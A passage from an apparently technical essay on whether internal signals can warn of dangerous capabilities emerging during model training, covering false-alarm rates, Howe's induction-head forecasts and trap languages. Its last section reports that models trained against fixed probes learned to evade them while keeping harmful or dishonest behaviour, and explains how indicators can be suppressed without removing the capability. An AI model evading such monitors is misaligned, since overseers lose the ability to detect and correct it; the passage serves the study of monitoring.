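Of the 92.5 runs with an alarm, 45 are dangerous, so the alarm is right 49% of the time. That is high enough to justify both extra tests and a pause under the illustrative costs used earlier, which made extra tests worthwhile when the chance of danger was above 1% (or about 7%, allowing for mistakes in the tests) and a pause worthwhile above 30%.

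But the 5% false-alarm rate here is for a whole run, and a developer would read the indicator many times. If there are 200 independent checks and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

About 823 of the 950 harmless runs would now have an alarm. If the alarm still catches 45 of the dangerous runs, it is right about 5% of the time. That is well below the 30% needed for a pause and also below the 7% needed for tests that make mistakes. It is above the simple 1% threshold, but 5% of the runs were dangerous to begin with, so the developer could do about as well by testing at random moments.

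The result also depends heavily on how common dangerous transitions are:

| Share of runs with a dangerous transition | Alarm right, with false alarms in 5% of other runs | Alarm right, with 200 checks at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 21% |
| 5% | 49% | 5% |
| 1% | 15% | 1% |

Nobody knows which row describes frontier runs. It probably differs between abilities, and it should change as models approach a dangerous level.

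To keep false alarms to 5% of harmless runs over 200 checks, a developer would need an indicator that gives a false alarm only about once in 3,900 readings. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so their readings are not independent, and a 1% false-alarm rate per check would affect fewer than 87% of harmless runs. The developer could reduce false alarms by waiting for two in a row. At the same 1% rate, if readings were independent, this would cut false alarms to about 2% of harmless runs, and 70% of alarms would be correct if the indicator still caught 90% of dangerous runs. Waiting helps much less if a false rise usually lasts into the next checkpoint.

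Tracking several abilities makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tracked RankMe on 20 sets of prompts, and each set had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per run, 64% of harmless runs would have at least one false alarm.

Real detectors can look impressive and still have this weakness. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that small transformers gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples of modular addition. Their indicator measures how badly a simple linear model fits the recent changes in those probabilities. Because it scores answers, it isn't a geometric indicator, but it faces the same test. Given one run that groks and one that doesn't, it gives the grokking run the higher score about 93% of the time. Turning that score into an alarm is harder:

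| Alarm goes off when the error reaches | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Alarm right if 5% of runs have a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 5% |
| 10 times its baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 8% |
| 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 8% |

The last column applies Wang, Ying and Kanamori's rates to a setting where transitions are rare. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 times the baseline halves both the hits and the false alarms, so an alarm is no more likely to be right. The middle rule had a median lead of 1,068 steps when it was right. On another group of random seeds, the same rule almost never went off and caught none of the grokking runs. These rates are rough because they come from so few runs, but most work on early warning doesn't publish such rates at all.

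### Howe's test on induction heads

Howe set out to treat early warning as forecasting, with rules fixed in advance and control runs in which the ability could never appear. The 30 small transformers already described learned an artificial language with repeated passages, which made induction heads useful. Howe compared them with 15 control runs, of which ten trained on text without repetition and five had only one layer.

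The alarm went off when a previous-token head's score for attending to the preceding token passed 0.10. Howe dated the ability to the point where the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats makes the right token about seven times as likely.

Induction heads appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came first in all 30 runs. Like the training loss, it predicted the order in which the runs developed them with a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss. The models also improved slightly at copying before that ability jumped, but the early improvement was almost unrelated to when the jump came (a correlation of −0.03). This is a point in favour of internal signals, since a developer relying on partial test scores would have known that something was happening but not when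 it would finish.

Howe's forecast was 975 steps after the alarm, plus or minus about 150. Howe used half of the 30 runs to set that margin, and the forecast was right in the other 15.

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the whole rule in a public record before training new models:

| What changed | Ability appeared in the forecast interval | Blocked runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
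| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These results are strong, but both changes happened to leave the speed of learning about the same. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so a forecast of "975 steps later" would have been wrong.

The proportion was much more stable. It was typically 84%, and it stayed between 74% and 90% in all 80 runs that Howe compared. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a multiple:

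ability appears between 1.11 and 1.36 × the alarm step

After an alarm at step 10,000, the ability should therefore appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600. In a third blind test, with another new learning rate, the ability appeared within the predicted interval in five of five runs, and the blocked runs had no false alarms. Five successes are still compatible with an interval that is right only 55% of the time. Howe has no tested explanation for the proportion and doesn't know whether it would be the same for another ability or type of network.

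### The trap language

The blocked runs in the first language were easy to get right. Each token depended only on the one just before it, so looking further back didn't help the model predict the next token unless the text repeated. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the blocked runs anyway, but it didn't.

Howe then designed a trap language to make the alarm fail. In this language, the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head helps with ordinary prediction even in a network that can never develop induction heads. The head formed in all ten blocked runs on this language, between steps 650 and 4,400, and set off a false alarm each time.

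The repaired rule raises an alarm only when, at the same evaluation, the previous-token head has formed and the model has begun to improve at copying. Howe wrote this rule down before running the test. It gave no false alarms in the ten trap runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten trap-language runs where induction heads could form, it predicted their order perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

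Half of this rule is a test score, so the best-tested alarm in the field is not purely geometric. The copying score was a poor guide on its own. It was unrelated to when the jump happened in the first language, and it gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs in the trap language. Each half made up for a weakness in the other. But Howe could combine them only because researchers already knew what the ability was, had a partial test for it, and knew which circuit it needs.

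Frontier training probably resembles the trap language more than the first language. A large model learns from text about nearly everything, so most of its internal components will have several uses. A circuit that tracks how a program handles memory would help a model fix bugs as well as exploit them. If a developer treated that circuit as a precursor of hacking skill, the alarm would also go off for a model that was only becoming a better programmer.

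### Signals that failed in the same research

Howe succeeded with a named circuit, but the more general signals in the same research did badly. Before the work on language models, Howe had assembled 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. In many of them, changes to the training method had shifted when grokking occurred, by up to a factor of 100.

The weight norm, the overall size of the weights, gave useful warning under the original training method. When Howe tested it on runs with a changed method, its median lead fell to zero. A more elaborate forecaster, which combined several signals to suppress false alarms, had a median lead of 10,400 steps under the original method but failed in the same way. The new methods disturbed the features it used to avoid false alarms. A probe for the structure that the task requires kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was more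 prone to false alarms. On the arithmetic tasks, where some blocked runs closely resembled successful ones, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%.

Two other papers help explain why the weight norm is unreliable. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) found that small networks learning modular addition grokked when their weight norm had fallen to almost the same value every time, within 1–2% for a given task and weight decay. When the researchers held the norm 15% above this value, the networks still grokked, after about 13,400 steps. An alarm set to go off at the usual value would have missed them all, even though it would have looked excellent judging from the earlier runs. The pattern was also weaker in networks with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, because the overall size of the weights has less effect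 on what these networks compute.

The other paper, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026), shows the opposite error. Howe recorded the weight norm at every step of runs with an extra training signal that grouped examples by their correct answer, then forced ordinary runs to follow exactly the same norms. None of these 15 runs grokked, although all ten ordinary runs without forced norms did. One of the copied curves came from a run that had grokked unusually fast, so the same weight norms can occur with or without grokking.

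The label-free detector mentioned earlier failed most dramatically. Its 34,200-step lead did not hold up in a confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance. Of everything in the research, this detector comes closest to the general alarm a developer would want, and it would have looked like the best result without new blocked runs.

### What zero false alarms can establish

A count of zero does not mean a rate of zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a simple rule for drug trials: if no harm occurred in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For Howe's 33 blocked runs, this gives 9%. The exact formula, from *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, is

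upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which gives 8.7% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were that high, an alarm that caught 90% of dangerous transitions would be right about 35% of the time when 5% of runs contain one, compared with 49% in the earlier example. That is still just enough for a pause under the illustrative costs.

The alarm for emergent misalignment did not go off in any of Nghiem and colleagues' 12 runs that stayed harmless throughout. By the same formula, the true false-alarm rate for such runs could still be as high as 22%.

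A developer would need 59 blocked runs without a false alarm to put the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 5%, and 299 to put it at 1%. Either limit would apply only to runs similar to those in the sample. Howe's original alarm, based on the previous-token head alone, had no false alarms in 21 blocked runs on the simpler languages, which suggests a rate of at most 13%. In the trap language, its false alarm rate was 100%. A developer can therefore learn more from a few well-chosen traps than from many more runs of the same kind.

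### Calibrating an alarm for a run that happens once

Frontier developers have almost none of what made Howe's test possible. They train only one model per recipe, so they can't measure how much the timing varies between seeds. They have no blocked copy of the same run. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows of a precursor.

Public models don't fill the gap. Howe examined one run of each of five versions of Pythia and found that all five acquired the copying ability at about 2.1 billion tokens, probably because they had the same batch size and context length. Since the timing didn't vary, there was nothing for an alarm to predict beyond that shared point.

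A developer could train a group of smaller models instead. If each used 1% as much computation as the main run, 59 blocked runs would add 59% to the computation. At 0.1% each, they would add only 6%, but models that small might never learn the ability even without blocking. The developer then couldn't measure how many transitions the alarm catches. The threshold also might not carry over to the large model. In Howe's grokking runs, thresholds fitted on arithmetic didn't work on handwritten digits, and those fitted on digits didn't work on arithmetic.

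Blocking a dangerous ability is also harder than blocking induction heads. Howe only had to remove repetition from an artificial language. To block skill at exploiting software flaws, a developer might have to remove so much text about programming that the run would no longer resemble the real one. An alarm could appear to work when it was only responding to the missing text, much as Howe's label-free detector responded to changes in the training method.

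A partial substitute would be to test the indicator on harmless abilities within the main run. A developer could track it on hundreds of skills, such as rare languages or unusual kinds of puzzle, and record how often a change came before an improvement and how often nothing followed. This would provide hits, misses and false alarms at full scale. But the skills share the same weights and training schedule, so hundreds of them would amount to far fewer independent cases, just as Billa counted 120 transitions as about 40. The developer would also still be guessing that dangerous skills form in the same way as harmless ones.

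If a developer stops a run because of an alarm, nobody finds out whether the ability would have appeared, which makes it harder to learn how reliable the alarm is. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), which uses simple measurements to predict whether a run will fail, advises against stopping runs automatically because the run might have recovered or the prediction might have been wrong. For a geometric alarm, the better policy early on would probably be to save checkpoints, run tests and let training continue where that is safe, so that developers can check whether each alarm was right.

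### Training against the indicator

A developer who trusts an indicator might use it as a training target, for example by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the indicator rises. This would probably ruin the alarm, because training could keep the indicator low without preventing the dangerous capability.

For curvature there is an easy way out. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proved that, in common types of network, the weights can be rescaled to make the sharpness at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing anything the network computes. A tiny network shows how. Let its output be the product of two weights, u and v, and let the correct output be 1, so that

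L = ½ (uv − 1)²

At any minimum uv = 1, and the sharpness there is u² + v².

| u | v | Output | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A penalty on sharpness would move the network from the first row to the second. The monitor would show a fiftyfold drop, but the network's behaviour would not change. Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that sharpness and performance can change independently. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) found that several ways of lowering sharpness did not reliably help networks generalise, while batch normalisation improved generalisation without changing sharpness.

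Holding an indicator at a safe value can also seem to prevent an ability when it only delays it. Truong, Doan and colleagues trained 16 networks at their standard learning rate while keeping the weight norm 30% above its usual value at grokking. None grokked within 20,000 steps, and the team had concluded in an earlier report that a norm this high prevented grokking. But by step 30,000, at least 12 of the 16 had grokked.

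Using an indicator only to screen finished models is much safer than training models to pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which 10% of 1,000 models are aligned, and 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones pass a test. Ninety models of each kind pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If developers train every model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its weights to do so, nearly all the models pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%.

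Screening works in this example because the developer can discard failures and start again with a new idea. A frontier developer can't afford many complete runs, but it could keep returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings until the alarm no longer goes off. Each attempt is another opportunity for a dangerous ability to go undetected. If the alarm misses 10% of dangerous transitions, and the misses are independent, five attempts at a run that always produces the ability would include at least one miss 41% of the time.

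Updating the detector during training may help. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained language models against probes that detect harmful or dishonest content in their activations. The models soon learned to evade fixed probes while keeping the bad behaviour. When the researchers kept refitting the probes, the behaviour improved, and a new probe could still detect such content afterwards. But the refitting used labelled examples of the bad behaviour, and a general geometric alarm would have none for an ability that has not yet appeared.

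Keeping one indicator out of training is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one monitor sometimes weakens another that was not used in training. A developer who trains against any internal signal would therefore have to recheck the remaining alarms on new blocked runs.
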